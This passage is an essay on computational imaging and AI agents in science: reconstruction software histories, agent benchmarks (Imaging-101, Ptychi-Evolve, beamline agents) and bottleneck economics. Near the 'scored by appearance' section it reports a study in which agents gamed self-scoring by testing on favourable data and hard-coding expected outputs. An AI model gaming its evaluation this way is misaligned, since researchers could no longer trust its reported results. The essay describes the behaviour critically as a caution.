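|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron ptychography | Scanning transmission electron microscope | EMPAD (2016) | ePIE (2009) | 49 years (1969–2018), 2 of them after the detector |
| Localization microscopy | Fluorescence microscope | Light-activated proteins (2002), switchable dye pairs (2005), sensitive cameras (about 2001) | Fitting the centres of spots (1980s) | 11 years (1995–2006), 4 of them after the first suitable protein |
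| Black hole image | Radio telescopes and atomic clocks | Phased ALMA, 32-gigabit recorders (both in use by 2017) | CLEAN (1974) and newer regularized fits | 19 years (2000–2019), 2 of them after the observations |
| Learned MRI | Hospital scanner with a coil array | None in the scanner; stored raw scans for training (public from 2018) | Unrolled networks (2016) | 4 years (2016–2020) |
| Cryo-EM | Cryo-electron microscope | Direct detectors (about 2012) | RELION (2012) and frame alignment (2012–2013) | 18 years (1995–2013), about 1 of them after the detectors |
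| Laser phase plate | Cryo-electron microscope | Laser, mirrors and custom optics (2026) | Existing cryo-EM programs | 16 years (2010–2026) |

In most of these cases, the result came within four years of the last new hardware part, but that part took much longer to arrive. Learned MRI is the main exception, because its scanner was ready before the algorithm.

### New results from archived data

Progress can also come from applying new software to old data. In 1998 the Hubble Space Telescope photographed the star HR 8799, but nobody found a planet in the star's glare. Ten years later, astronomers using large telescopes on the ground announced three planets around it. In 2009 researchers found one of the three in the 1998 pictures by using Hubble images of other stars to predict the glare and subtract it. The search was easier because they knew where to look, but it also gave them the planet's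 position in 1998, which no newer telescope could measure.

In cryo-EM, RELION's developers reported in 2018 that their new version improved the resolution of public data sets by 0.2 to 0.7 Å over earlier versions. Zhang and colleagues provided a stronger case in 2026 when they recovered the ATP pocket from an existing data set. The 2026 reanalysis of the 2017 telescope recordings likewise strengthened the evidence for M87's ring without a new observation.

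These successes don't show how often an archive holds an undiscovered result, since researchers rarely publish a reanalysis that finds nothing. In each case, someone had kept data close to what the detector recorded. A cryo-EM user who saved only the sum of 40 frames can't realign them later, and a hospital that stored only finished images can't recover the original coil signals. Keeping everything can be expensive, since one telescope recording at 32 gigabits a second fills about 14 terabytes of storage an hour.

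## Giving the reconstruction work to AI agents

Researchers wrote almost all the reconstruction programs described so far. AI agents, which are language models that can run code and operate other software, can now do part of the reconstruction work. This work consists of six jobs: choosing a forward model, preparing the raw data, writing the solver (the code that computes the image), tuning it, running the microscope and judging the result. Agents have done useful work on the first five. There is much less evidence that they can judge the result, and many of their mistakes in the other jobs lead to images that look plausible.

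### Planning and writing the program

Chen and colleagues tested the first three jobs with Imaging-101, their collection of 57 tasks. An agent receives raw data and a description of the experiment, and must write a program that produces the image. The image passes if its correlation with a reference image is at least 90% of the original program's and its error is at most 110% of the original program's. If the original program has a correlation of 0.95 and an error of 0.10, the agent's image needs a correlation of at least 0.855 and an error of at most 0.11.

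The July 2026 results cover seven models, all using the same agent software with up to five attempts at each task. Claude 4.6 Opus did best, passing 17 tasks (29.8%). GPT-5.4 passed 19.3%, and the other five passed between 7% and 14%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed 32 tasks (56.1%). Chen and colleagues think much of the difference is because it could install software and explore files freely. But it also worked as a single agent instead of a team with five roles, which may have contributed.

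Separate tests looked at the plans and the code for each job. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Job | Plans that specialists accepted | Tasks with all the code correct | Individual functions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 68% | 69% | 82% |
| Forward model | 76% | 45% | 83% |
| Solver | 88% | 31% | 70% |

The models could usually name a suitable solver but often couldn't write one that worked. Their plans for preparing the data were worse, because preparation depends on small conversions that specialists take for granted and papers often leave out.

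A forward model in these tasks has about ten functions, and 45% of the forward models were completely correct. If each function had an independent 83% chance of being correct, only about 15% of the models would have been. The rate was higher because the failures were concentrated in one or two difficult functions, typically the one that predicts the data or the one that carries a mismatch back to the image. A specialist with little time should check those functions first.

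A good plan mattered more than perfect code. Claude 4.6 Opus passed 45% of the tasks for which it had a correct plan and 14% of the others. In Fourier ptychography, four of the seven models planned to use a general-purpose optimizer instead of the standard solver. In some plans, the model named the standard solver but rejected it as unnecessary.

These tests were easier than designing a new instrument in two ways. Each description explained the physics and suggested a family of algorithms, and after each attempt the agents learned how well their image matched the hidden reference, feedback that the builder of a new instrument usually can't give. In a provisional breakdown by age, the average success rate was 43% for methods from the 1990s and 5% for those from the 2020s. The newer methods need about twice as much code, and the models' training data probably included more of the older code,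 so it is unclear how much each factor contributed to the gap.

Newer models have overtaken all seven, so the success rates are out of date. The kinds of mistake are likely to stay relevant longer, because ordinary software checks don't catch many of them.

### Errors that run without warning

In 42% of the failures that Chen and colleagues examined, the code was internally consistent but used the wrong sign, scale, order of axes or normalization. Such code runs normally and often produces a believable picture.

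The clearest example comes from MRI. To combine the signals from several coils into a first image, a program should calculate

image = Σ_c S_c* · F⁻¹(y_c) / √(Σ_c |S_c|²)

where S_c and y_c are again the sensitivity and data of coil c, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. All seven models left out the division. Suppose the squared sensitivities add up to 1 at one point in the body and 0.25 at another. The missing factor is 1 at the first point, so nothing changes there, but the second point comes out half as bright as it should. The image has the right size and shows the right anatomy, so it passed every check except a direct comparison with the correct numbers. The false shading then carried over into the final reconstruction.

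Chen and colleagues ran Claude 4.6 Opus on this task 50 times. It made the same mistake in 47 runs and produced the right formula in the other three. Taking the most common answer from several runs would lower the success rate. With a 6% chance of success per run, a majority of five runs would be right only about 0.2% of the time.

A missing conversion before the reconstruction can do similar damage. One task uses laser light reflected off a wall to image an object hidden around a corner. The returning intensity falls with the fourth power of the object's distance r, but the algorithm requires a wave whose amplitude falls as 1/r. The program has to multiply the intensity by the square of the travel time and then take the square root. If the object is twice as far away, the intensity is 1/16 as great. Multiplying by 4 gives 1/4, and the square root is 1/2, as the algorithm requires. None of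 the seven plans included both steps correctly, yet the program produces a plausible image without them.

Agents correct obvious errors much better than subtle ones. In an X-ray tomography task with only 30 views, Claude 4.6 Opus began with arrays of the wrong size and a large error in the image. It corrected the arrays and reduced the error, and by the fifth round its image had a correlation of 0.965 with the reference.

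A passing score can also hide a wrong assumption. When asked to reconstruct a video of a black hole, Claude 4.6 Opus ignored the recommended model of how the gas moves and treated successive frames as nearly identical. Its program passed because the gas in the test moved slowly, but it could fail if the gas moved faster.

Chen and colleagues recommend giving agents a library of checked code for each kind of instrument, so that they don't have to remember every convention. Another approach, used in *Agentic MR sequence development* (Zaiss, Aly and colleagues, 2026), is to give the agent a physics-based validation report as well as any error messages. The agent uses the report to revise its code for a pulse sequence, the timed radio pulses and magnetic field changes that an MRI scanner uses to collect data.

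### Evolving new priors for ptychography

Tuning a solver usually means adjusting the weight of a prior that someone has already written. Ptychi-Evolve, a system from Argonne National Laboratory and Rice University, searches for the prior itself. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Algorithm Discovery for Ptychography via Evolutionary LLM Reasoning*, describe a loop built around OpenAI's o3 model:

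1. Give the language model a description of the specimen, the expected artifacts, and earlier attempts with their scores. It can also search the web for relevant papers.
2. Have it write a regularization function, a short piece of code that adjusts the image in each round of the reconstruction.
3. Check the code for unsafe operations and run the reconstruction with it. If it crashes, return the error message to the model for up to two repairs.
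4. Score the resulting image against a reference.
5. Store the code, its score and the versions it came from.
6. Ask for a new function, or for a variation on a good one. The model can adjust its numbers, alter its method or combine it with another. Then return to step 3.

The first five to ten attempts are all new functions, so the later steps start with some variety. To combine two functions, the language model reads both and merges their methods, while a traditional genetic algorithm would splice them at random. In a test with a two-layer specimen, one useful penalty appeared in generation 6 and another in generation 28. The score jumped at about generation 69, when the model first combined the two penalties.

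Yin and colleagues tried the system on three data sets. The gains in the table are relative to a reconstruction with no regularization.

| Data | Reference image | Functions tried | Gain in structural similarity | Gain in peak signal-to-noise ratio | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray measurements of a computer chip | Long reconstruction of the same data | 100 | 0.26 | 8.3 dB | 16.5 hours |
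| Simulated low-dose electron data for the protein apoferritin | Ground truth | 147 | 0.12 | 3.2 dB | 29.5 hours |
| Simulated X-ray data for two layers | Ground truth | 97 | 0.18 | 8.0 dB | 10.5 hours |

A gain of 8.3 decibels (dB) means that the average squared error fell by a factor of 10^0.83, or almost 7. But this figure is for the chip, which had no ground truth, so the reference was a reconstruction run for 10,000 rounds. The comparison took place after 3,000 rounds, when the structural similarity was 0.79 with the new function and 0.52 without it. The ordinary reconstruction gradually caught up when it ran for longer, so the new function mainly saved computing time. The score doesn't show that the new function recovered detail the older program couldn't, and reproducing any false structure in the long reconstruction would raise the score.

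The two simulated tests are stronger evidence because the true images were known. The protein showed the smallest improvement, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the low dose.

The choice of baseline makes all three results look better than they should, because a specialist would normally add some regularization by hand. Yin and colleagues also chose each winning function and measured its gain on the same data set. They expect a function found for one specimen to transfer poorly to others, so a user may have to repeat the search.

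For the chip, the winning code suppresses the strongest repeating patterns in the image, which removes the false grid that an evenly spaced scan can create. But a chip also contains regularly spaced metal lines, and a filter that selects patterns by strength could weaken those too. For the simulated two-layer specimen, the code penalizes edges that appear in the same place in both layers. This suited the specimen because its layers had different features, but in many crystals the columns of atoms run straight through every layer. The 2021 reconstruction of praseodymium scandate used nearly the opposite prior, making the coarse features of its layers more alike.

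A specialist can read the code and object to such an assumption, as with a hand-written prior. But the code can be long. For example, the two-layer winner combines four penalties with its own optimizer and a changing step size.

### Running microscopes and beamlines

Agents can also collect the data. *EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to focus an X-ray microscope at Argonne's synchrotron. The agent repeatedly scanned a thin line on a test target and moved the lens to find where the line looked narrowest, while ordinary code calculated the line's width and corrected for sideways drift. Starting at −200 millimetres, the agent moved the lens in 2-millimetre steps until the line became wider, then searched the last interval in smaller steps and settled on −193.5 millimetres. It tried eight positions in all.

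The agent was weaker at reading positions from a picture. When it searched a specimen for a wheel-shaped pattern, it found the pattern but didn't centre it exactly. Du and colleagues point out that a person could have read the right coordinates from the axes one step earlier. To protect the instrument, their software rejects motor positions outside a safe range, and users can require a person to approve each action.

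In *TEM Agent*, Wall, Pattison and colleagues (2025) connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to an electron microscope at Berkeley. The model recorded a series of images at different tilts, refocusing after each move. For a ptychography scan, it looked up settings from earlier successful experiments, then used a calculator supplied by the researchers. This gave a step of 2.2 Å and a beam 30.6 nanometres out of focus, for an overlap of 85%. The researchers computed the final image of a gold particle separately.

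Wall and colleagues gave the model only summary numbers, such as the spread of brightness, because sending images had produced mixed results in early trials and made each request more expensive. The same request could lead to a different sequence of actions each time. The model could use only a fixed set of commands, which the researchers had designed so that misuse wouldn't damage the microscope.

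The longest of these trials took place at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where a team of Claude Code agents mapped films of nanoparticles with X-rays for more than 50 hours over three sessions. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) report that one scientist and the agents could set up an experiment in about two hours. Setting up a basic version had previously taken about six hours and usually needed three experts. When the scientist asked for a change, such as a new search region, the first measurement using it came a median of 22 minutes later.

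One mistake at Brookhaven closely resembled the silent errors in reconstruction code. The scientist had set the minimum step to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the setting had no effect, and the beam kept landing on a 0.05-millimetre grid. The scientist noticed this in a plot of the measured positions, and another agent corrected the code. The agents also caught human mistakes, including a value wrong by a factor of ten. Between 59% and 68% of all corrections involved more than one participant. These shares are approximate because AI models classified the messages, though Luthra and colleagues checked samples by hand.

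In most of these systems, established programs do the calculations and the language model chooses what to do next. Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) made this division a rule in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*. They asked an agent how regions of different electrical polarization affect the way a ceramic switches when a voltage is applied. The agent chose what kind of place to measure, while fixed algorithms picked the exact coordinates, moved the tip and analysed the response. After 13 locations, the agent reported that polarization and distance from a region's boundary varied together in the area it could scan, so their effects couldn't be separated. This judgment was useful because more measurements of the same area wouldn't have answered the question.

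*A closed-loop agentic research environment for MRI development within Siemens IDEA platform* (2026) describes agents that write and debug pulse sequences for a commercial MRI scanner. The agents receive feedback from simulations, reconstructed images and the scanner itself, while researchers guide and review their work.

### Choosing an agent for a new task

In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) found little support for expecting the agent with the best test scores to be the best choice for a laboratory's next experiment. At the microscope maker Zeiss, they tried 105 versions of an agent that controls an X-ray microscope, varying the language model, the number of agents and the documents they could consult. They recorded 1,949 runs over 53 tests, then trained a statistical model to predict which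 runs would succeed.

The researchers scored the statistical model's predictions by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.78 for new versions of the agent on familiar tests, but only 0.55 for unfamiliar tests. The model had mostly learned which tests were hard, rather than which versions of the agent were good.

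In successful runs, one version of the agent still completed five jobs that weren't among the 53 tests. It centred a plastic object, measured its sides at about 29 millimetres, chose an exposure, recorded a three-dimensional scan and counted the five large pores inside. Over three repeats, counting the pores was the least reliable step because the agent had to write new analysis code each time. Moving the stage and setting the geometry were more reliable because the agent could use tested tools. Benchmarks are useful for checking whether a software update has broken anything, but a laboratory should try several versions of the agent on its own task before relying on one.

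### When a search is scored by appearance

Ptychi-Evolve needs a score for every image, but a specimen that nobody has imaged has no reference image to compare against. The system can therefore accept scores from a person or from an AI model that looks at the image, although Yin and colleagues haven't tested these options yet. Such a model might look for sharp edges, an even background and no ripples. A correct image often has these qualities, but so does one in which the program has turned noise into an edge or erased a faint object.

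The three-pixel instrument shows how a search can exploit this. Suppose the score is contrast, the difference between the brightest and dimmest pixels. The true image, (2, 3, 4), scores 2. The alternatives (1, 4, 3) and (0, 5, 2), which fit the data equally well, score 3 and 5. Checking the fit therefore won't stop the search from choosing (0, 5, 2). A longer search is more likely to choose it because it tries more ways of raising the score.

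Random errors in the scores add to the problem. If 100 functions are equally good and their scores scatter with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.125 above the average by chance. Scoring that function again independently removes this false gain, but not a consistent bias toward sharp edges.

An image's appearance can still be a good guide to a narrow question, such as whether the image is in focus. Wall and colleagues had their agent adjust the focus to maximize the spread of brightness in the image. This worked because blurring reduces the spread when the specimen and exposure stay the same. The measure can mislead if the exposure changes. Noise also adds to the spread, so a noisier image could appear better focused. For example, a pattern with a standard deviation of 100 and noise with a standard deviation of 50 have a combined standard deviation of √(100²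 + 50²), or about 112.

Agents may also exploit a score more directly. Luthra and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and colleagues in which agents had to improve scientific machine-learning models. When the agents could score their own work, they inflated the results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data or writing the expected outputs into the code. Zhong's team then had one separate agent score each result on data withheld from the search, and another check how each gain arose. For a new instrument, the independent score could come from withheld readings or a reference sample. The search must not have access to either, because after enough attempts it could fit them too.

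## Estimating how much time software can save on the way to a new instrument

Someone still has to build the hardware and check the results, so AI agents that write reconstruction software ten times faster than people won't necessarily deliver a new instrument ten times sooner. A builder can estimate the time saved by listing the steps that must happen in sequence and shortening only those that AI can do.

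Suppose a hypothetical new kind of microscope needs 8 years of software development, then 8 years of hardware development, then 4 years of validation, for a total of 20 years. If AI does the software work ten times faster, that step shrinks to 0.8 years and the total falls to 12.8 years. Even if AI reduced the software work to no time at all, hardware development and validation would still take 12 years.

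If the hardware already exists, the project takes 12 years without AI and 4.8 years with it, and can never take less than 4. The AI saves 7.2 years whether or not the hardware exists. Using an existing machine saves another 8 years, and would save the same 8 if people wrote all the software.

Computer engineers use the same calculation, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science:

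speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI can shorten, and S is how many times faster AI makes that share. With new hardware, software takes 8 of the 20 years, so f is 0.4 and the overall speed-up is 1.56. With existing hardware, f is 0.67 and the overall speed-up is 2.5. As S grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 1.67 with new hardware and 3 with existing hardware. Duraisamy cautions that the shares may not stay fixed, because more capable AI could change which steps slow the work.

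### When steps overlap or AI shortens more of them

The saving can disappear if programmers would have written the software while waiting for the hardware. In the example, each job takes 8 years, so doing them at the same time cuts the total to 12 years without AI, and writing the software faster then saves nothing. But programmers usually need real data to finish their work. If the last 2 years of software development have to wait for the finished machine, the project takes 14 years without AI and 12.2 with it.

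AI may also speed up the hardware work. Suppose the 8 years consist of four rounds, each with 6 months of design followed by 18 months of building and testing. Designing ten times faster would save 1.8 years. Getting the machine right in two rounds instead of four would save 4 years, even at the old design speed.

Amodei suggests that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and so aim the second round better. But he thinks experiments and hardware design need some minimum number of rounds. He gives the design of microscopes as one reason to doubt that a century of progress in biology could fit into a year.

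Part of the validation may also be computing, such as tests on simulated objects or withheld data. The last two rows of the table assume that computing is half of the validation work and that AI does that half ten times faster.

| Assumptions (all invented) | Years without AI | Years with AI | Years if AI's share took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware, one step after another | 20 | 12.8 | 12 |
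| Existing hardware, one step after another | 12 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Software written while the hardware is under construction | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Same, but the last 2 years of software need the finished machine | 14 | 12.2 | 12 |
| New hardware, with AI also speeding up its design | 20 | 11.0 | 10 |
| Same, with two rounds of hardware instead of four | 20 | 7.9 | 7 |
| Same, with half of the validation ten times faster | 20 | 6.1 | 5 |
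| Existing hardware, with half of the validation ten times faster | 12 | 3.0 | 2 |

Adapting an existing machine saves 8 years compared with building a new one if AI speeds up only the software work. If AI also speeds up hardware and validation, the saving shrinks to about 3 years.

### When many instruments are waiting

Looking at a single project can understate the benefit. Suppose better software could give ten kinds of existing machine a new ability, but only one team can write it, one machine at a time. If each program takes 8 years to write, the team finishes the tenth after 80 years, and 4 years of validation bring the total to 84. With AI, the tenth program is ready after 8 years and validated by year 12. The wait for the tenth instrument falls by a factor of 7, although no single project can speed up by more than a factor of 3 because validation still takes 4 years.

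This assumes that ten laboratories can validate their instruments independently. If one laboratory had to validate all ten in turn, the tenth instrument would not be ready for about 41 years.

Software also takes less time to copy than hardware. A factory that builds 50 microscopes a year needs 20 years to supply 1,000 laboratories. The owners of 1,000 existing microscopes can all install a new program right away if their microscopes have suitable detectors, but most conventional microscopes lack the detectors needed for electron ptychography.

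### The case for a large effect

Many machines are already installed, software is easy to copy, and some good ideas for using those machines better went unused for decades. If many more such ideas remain unused, AI could work on all of them at once. It could also help find them. A forward model and a description of the noise are often enough to calculate whether a detector already records a missing detail, so agents could screen many kinds of machine before anyone worked on the hardware.

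Amodei thinks AI could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, and his list of such discoveries includes advanced light and electron microscopes. He argues that a small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He adds that many successful projects were small or began as afterthoughts, and that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

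Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it as a general editing tool. He concludes that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

The CRISPR example shows that an idea can be the last missing part, as the iterative algorithm was for X-ray ptychography, but not how often this happens. People remember the neglected ideas that eventually worked, and nobody has a list of those that looked just as promising and would have failed. Amodei's tenfold estimate also covers every kind of new tool, including those that need new chemistry or apparatus, so it is not a forecast for software running on existing machines.

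Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, identifies slow experiments and inadequate measurement tools as the main physical bottlenecks in biology. If that is right, software that improves thousands of existing microscopes would relieve the measurement bottleneck.

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss research in general, but two of their arguments apply here. AI systems could reuse existing data, so a shortage of new experiments wouldn't stop all progress. They could also do the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing experiments and analysing the results, which would get far more out of each hour on a scarce machine. Laboratories could then run more of these experiments in parallel, first with people doing the physical work and later with robots.

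Software has made up for limited hardware in robotics. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) points to programs that let robots do delicate work that many people had expected clumsy hardware to prevent. It predicts that the main limits on growth after 2030 will be things like energy rather than human labour. A robot can retry a failed grip, though, whereas a microscope can't take another image of a frozen protein that the electron beam has destroyed.

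### The case for a small effect

Reconstruction software can improve only until it uses all the information in the data. If a program uses half the information that the electrons carry, replacing it with a perfect one has the same effect as doubling the dose. Because detail improves with the square root of the dose, this would improve the finest detail from 4 Å to about 2.8 Å, and no later program could improve it further without a new assumption about the specimen. Programs that fit isolated fluorescent molecules have little left to gain, because the best fits already come close to the Cramér–Rao bound.

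A program also can't recover a spatial frequency that no telescope measured, make an old camera count faster or make a non-blinking dye blink. In most of the six historical cases, the result came within four years of the last new hardware part, so faster programming after that part arrived could have saved at most four years.

Validation could become slower if AI produces more results than people can check. In *Could AI slow science?*, Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor compare much of the effort to speed up research to adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth. They note that the yearly number of scientific papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while most measures suggest that progress stayed constant or slowed. They admit that these measures are crude. One doesn't count AlphaFold, whose creators won a Nobel Prize, as a disruptive advance.

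Their evidence about mistakes in software is more directly relevant to computed images. Peer reviewers rarely examine the code behind a paper, and often they can't. The researchers behind 1,800 biomedical papers had promised to share their data and code, but for 93% of the papers they didn't. In *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan report serious errors in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. One common error was training a program on data that was later used to test it, which makes the program look more accurate than it is.

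Failed programs could cancel the saving. In the example with existing hardware, each attempt takes 0.8 years of AI programming and 4 years of validation. If half the programs fail at the end of validation and the builder has to start over, the project takes two attempts on average, or 9.6 years. If fewer than 40% succeed, the average is longer than the original 12 years, assuming that the slower human-written program would have passed the first time. Early checks would catch many failures before the 4 years were up, but agents' mistakes in reconstruction code often produce plausible images, so they can be hard to catch.

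*AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a piece in *Science*, reports that publishers need more human effort to check AI-generated papers, which makes publishing slower and more expensive. Users also need time to adopt a new instrument. A hospital, for example, needs more than good test images before it replaces a scan that its doctors know how to read.

Narayanan and Kapoor's letter cites a study of six fields, which found that research using AI moved towards problems with plenty of data and away from new questions. This shift could help old instruments, which have full archives, but draw people away from building new ones. The letter also reports that researchers who adopt AI publish 67% more papers and receive three times as many citations, which gives them a strong incentive to work on problems that already have data.

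Both texts date from mid-2025 and are about science in general. A reader of the essay objected that it describes the language models of the time, while the forecasts it criticises are about much more capable ones. The objection is fair about coding mistakes, because better models may make fewer of them and could check other people's code. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want AI developers to build tools that find errors. More capable models would do less to shorten the time a biologist needs to prepare a reference sample.

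### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe the dispute in terms of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the idea with a car. Even if some of its parts could handle 300 miles an hour, the weakest parts limit its top speed.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this idea to laboratories and names microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators among the machines that could remain bottlenecks. His model is more generous than Amdahl's law because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the slower tasks. If AI did its share of the work infinitely fast, with bottlenecks of the strength he considers typical, the rate of progress would rise by a factor of

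1/r²

where r is the share of the present budget that pays for tasks AI doesn't improve. Suppose a laboratory spends two-thirds of its budget on people and a third on machines and materials. If all the present machine tasks became infinitely productive, r would be 2/3 and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives a factor of 1.5, and moving the saved money to the remaining tasks gives another 1.5. If AI could do only half of those machine tasks, r would be 5/6 and the total would be just 1.44.

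Much larger gains require AI to take over people's work as well. Jones calculates that progress could be up to 225 times as fast if AI did 90% of that work, but this assumes that the microscopes and accelerators also become infinitely productive. If half the machine budget still pays for apparatus that AI can't improve, r is 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 0.23, and the formula gives a factor of only 18. An 18-fold speedup would still transform a field, but it is less than a tenth of the possible gain, even though the unimproved apparatus takes only a sixth of the original budget.

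The square in the formula comes from an estimate that Jones and a colleague made in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They looked at how results varied with the people on a team, not with the machines, so the figure may not hold for instruments. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

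MacAskill and Moorhouse instead account for bottlenecks by raising the amount of research effort required. In their simple model, research effort must grow about 1,000-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and even their conservative scenario has AI research effort growing ten-million-fold. That is far more than required if extra thinking can make up for the shortage of equipment, but it helps little if the remaining steps take a fixed amount of time. In the 20-year example, increasing the speed of software work from 10 times to 10,000 times saves less than 10 months.

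The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI can change the slow steps. Building two rounds of hardware instead of four, or using one reference sample to answer three questions, would save years that faster coding can't. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress can be rapid even if a few fields stand still, because advances in mathematics or computational biology could make up for a lack of them in particle physics. That is reasonable for science as a whole, but a physicist who needs collider data would still have to wait just as long.

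Other recent forecasts are even broader. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large economic gains will have to wait until AI has automated most of the weak links. He notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a figure of only 4% more output by 2040 from a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti. This figure is for the whole economy, so we can infer little from it about a microscope that already has the right detector.

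The optimistic forecasts are just as general. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as expecting a "golden era" of discovery within ten years, but describes its own position as cautiously ambivalent. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at the same company, writes about using AI to overcome the hardest bottlenecks in science, and his examples are protein structures and new materials. DeBardeleben's 2026 argument about missing measurements is more relevant, though it applies most clearly to colliders.

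### Observations that would separate the two views

The most direct test is to measure the rate of new results from archived data. Someone could choose a collection of recordings made before 2020, let agents reanalyse them and count the findings that later measurements confirm. New detectors couldn't account for these findings, because the recordings are older than the detectors. The count should also include the searches that produced no findings.

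Later years would be more informative than the first, when a burst of discoveries would fit both views, since even a nearly exhausted archive may hold a few neglected results. If a fixed archive yields 40 confirmed results in the first year, 20 in the second and 10 in the third, it is running out, and at that rate the total will approach 80. If it yields 40 every year, old recordings hold much more than the pessimists expect.

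It would help to record which part of each new instrument, hardware or software, arrived last. If AI removes a software bottleneck, more new abilities should appear on machines with no new hardware. If hardware is the main limit, new abilities should still come soon after new detectors, dyes or lasers, even if the delay shrinks from years to weeks. Counting the rounds of hardware each project goes through would show whether AI is improving the designs or only producing them faster.

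A growing backlog of unchecked images would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Researchers in a field could measure the backlog by publishing how many computed images they produce each year and how many of those someone has tested with a reference sample or a different instrument.

Benjamin Jones proposes measuring the bottlenecks. Researchers would divide a project into tasks, compare AI with people on each one, and vary the effort on individual tasks to see how much the final result changes. He cites PaperBench, which divides the work of reproducing 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system could do 21% of them in 2025. A similar list for an instrument would have to include aligning the optics, preparing the specimen and waiting for parts, which a test of reading papers and writing code doesn't cover.
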